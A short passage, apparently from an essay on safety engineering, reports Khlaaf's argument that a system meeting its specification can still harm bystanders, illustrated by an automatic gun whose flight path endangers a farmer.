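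Khlaaf warns against treating specification failure as the whole of safety, because a system that does exactly what its makers intended can still hurt other people. An automatic gun might follow the army's scale of points perfectly and still endanger a farmer whose field lies under the flight path, if the officers who wrote the scale never thought about falling wreckage. A single safety assessment would need to cover that case as well as the enemy's false signals and the badly chosen score.
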